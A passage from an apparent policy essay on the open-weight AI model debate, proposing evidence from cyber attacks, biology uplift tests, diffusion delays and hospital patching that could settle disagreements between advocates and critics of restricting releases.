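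Much of the disagreement is about whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers, and the letter's signatories think the opposite. Cyber security should provide evidence soon. If open-weight models matched Mythos Preview for a year and successful attacks on well-maintained software didn't rise, the case for holding back hacking skills would be much weaker. In biology, researchers could test whether an open-weight model makes novices better at harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the difficult steps in making a weapon. A large improvement should persuade the signatories to accept tests that can block a release. If repeated trials found no improvement, Amodei's fears about novices would be harder to defend.

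People also disagree about how long restrictions can delay the spread of a capability. Kapoor and Narayanan assume a few months at most. They would have to reconsider if the delay grew to two years under the new chip rule and the defences against distillation. If it stayed at a few months despite both, supporters of restrictions would have to justify much more intrusive controls or accept a short delay.

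Resilience depends on whether organisations use the time they get. Governments could fund a group of hospitals and power companies and measure how quickly they install urgent updates. If two years of generous funding made little difference, preparation couldn't be the main defence for these organisations.

Stout's approach depends on where attackers run their models. Stricter monitoring could stop many serious attacks if most of them pass through hosted services, but it would achieve little if attackers mostly use private machines. The Vapor Panda attacks don't show which is the case.

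People who want more American open-weight models assume that China will publish capable ones anyway. If China began refusing export licences for its largest models, an American release could be the first to make a dangerous capability public, and would be much harder to justify as a safer alternative to a Chinese model.
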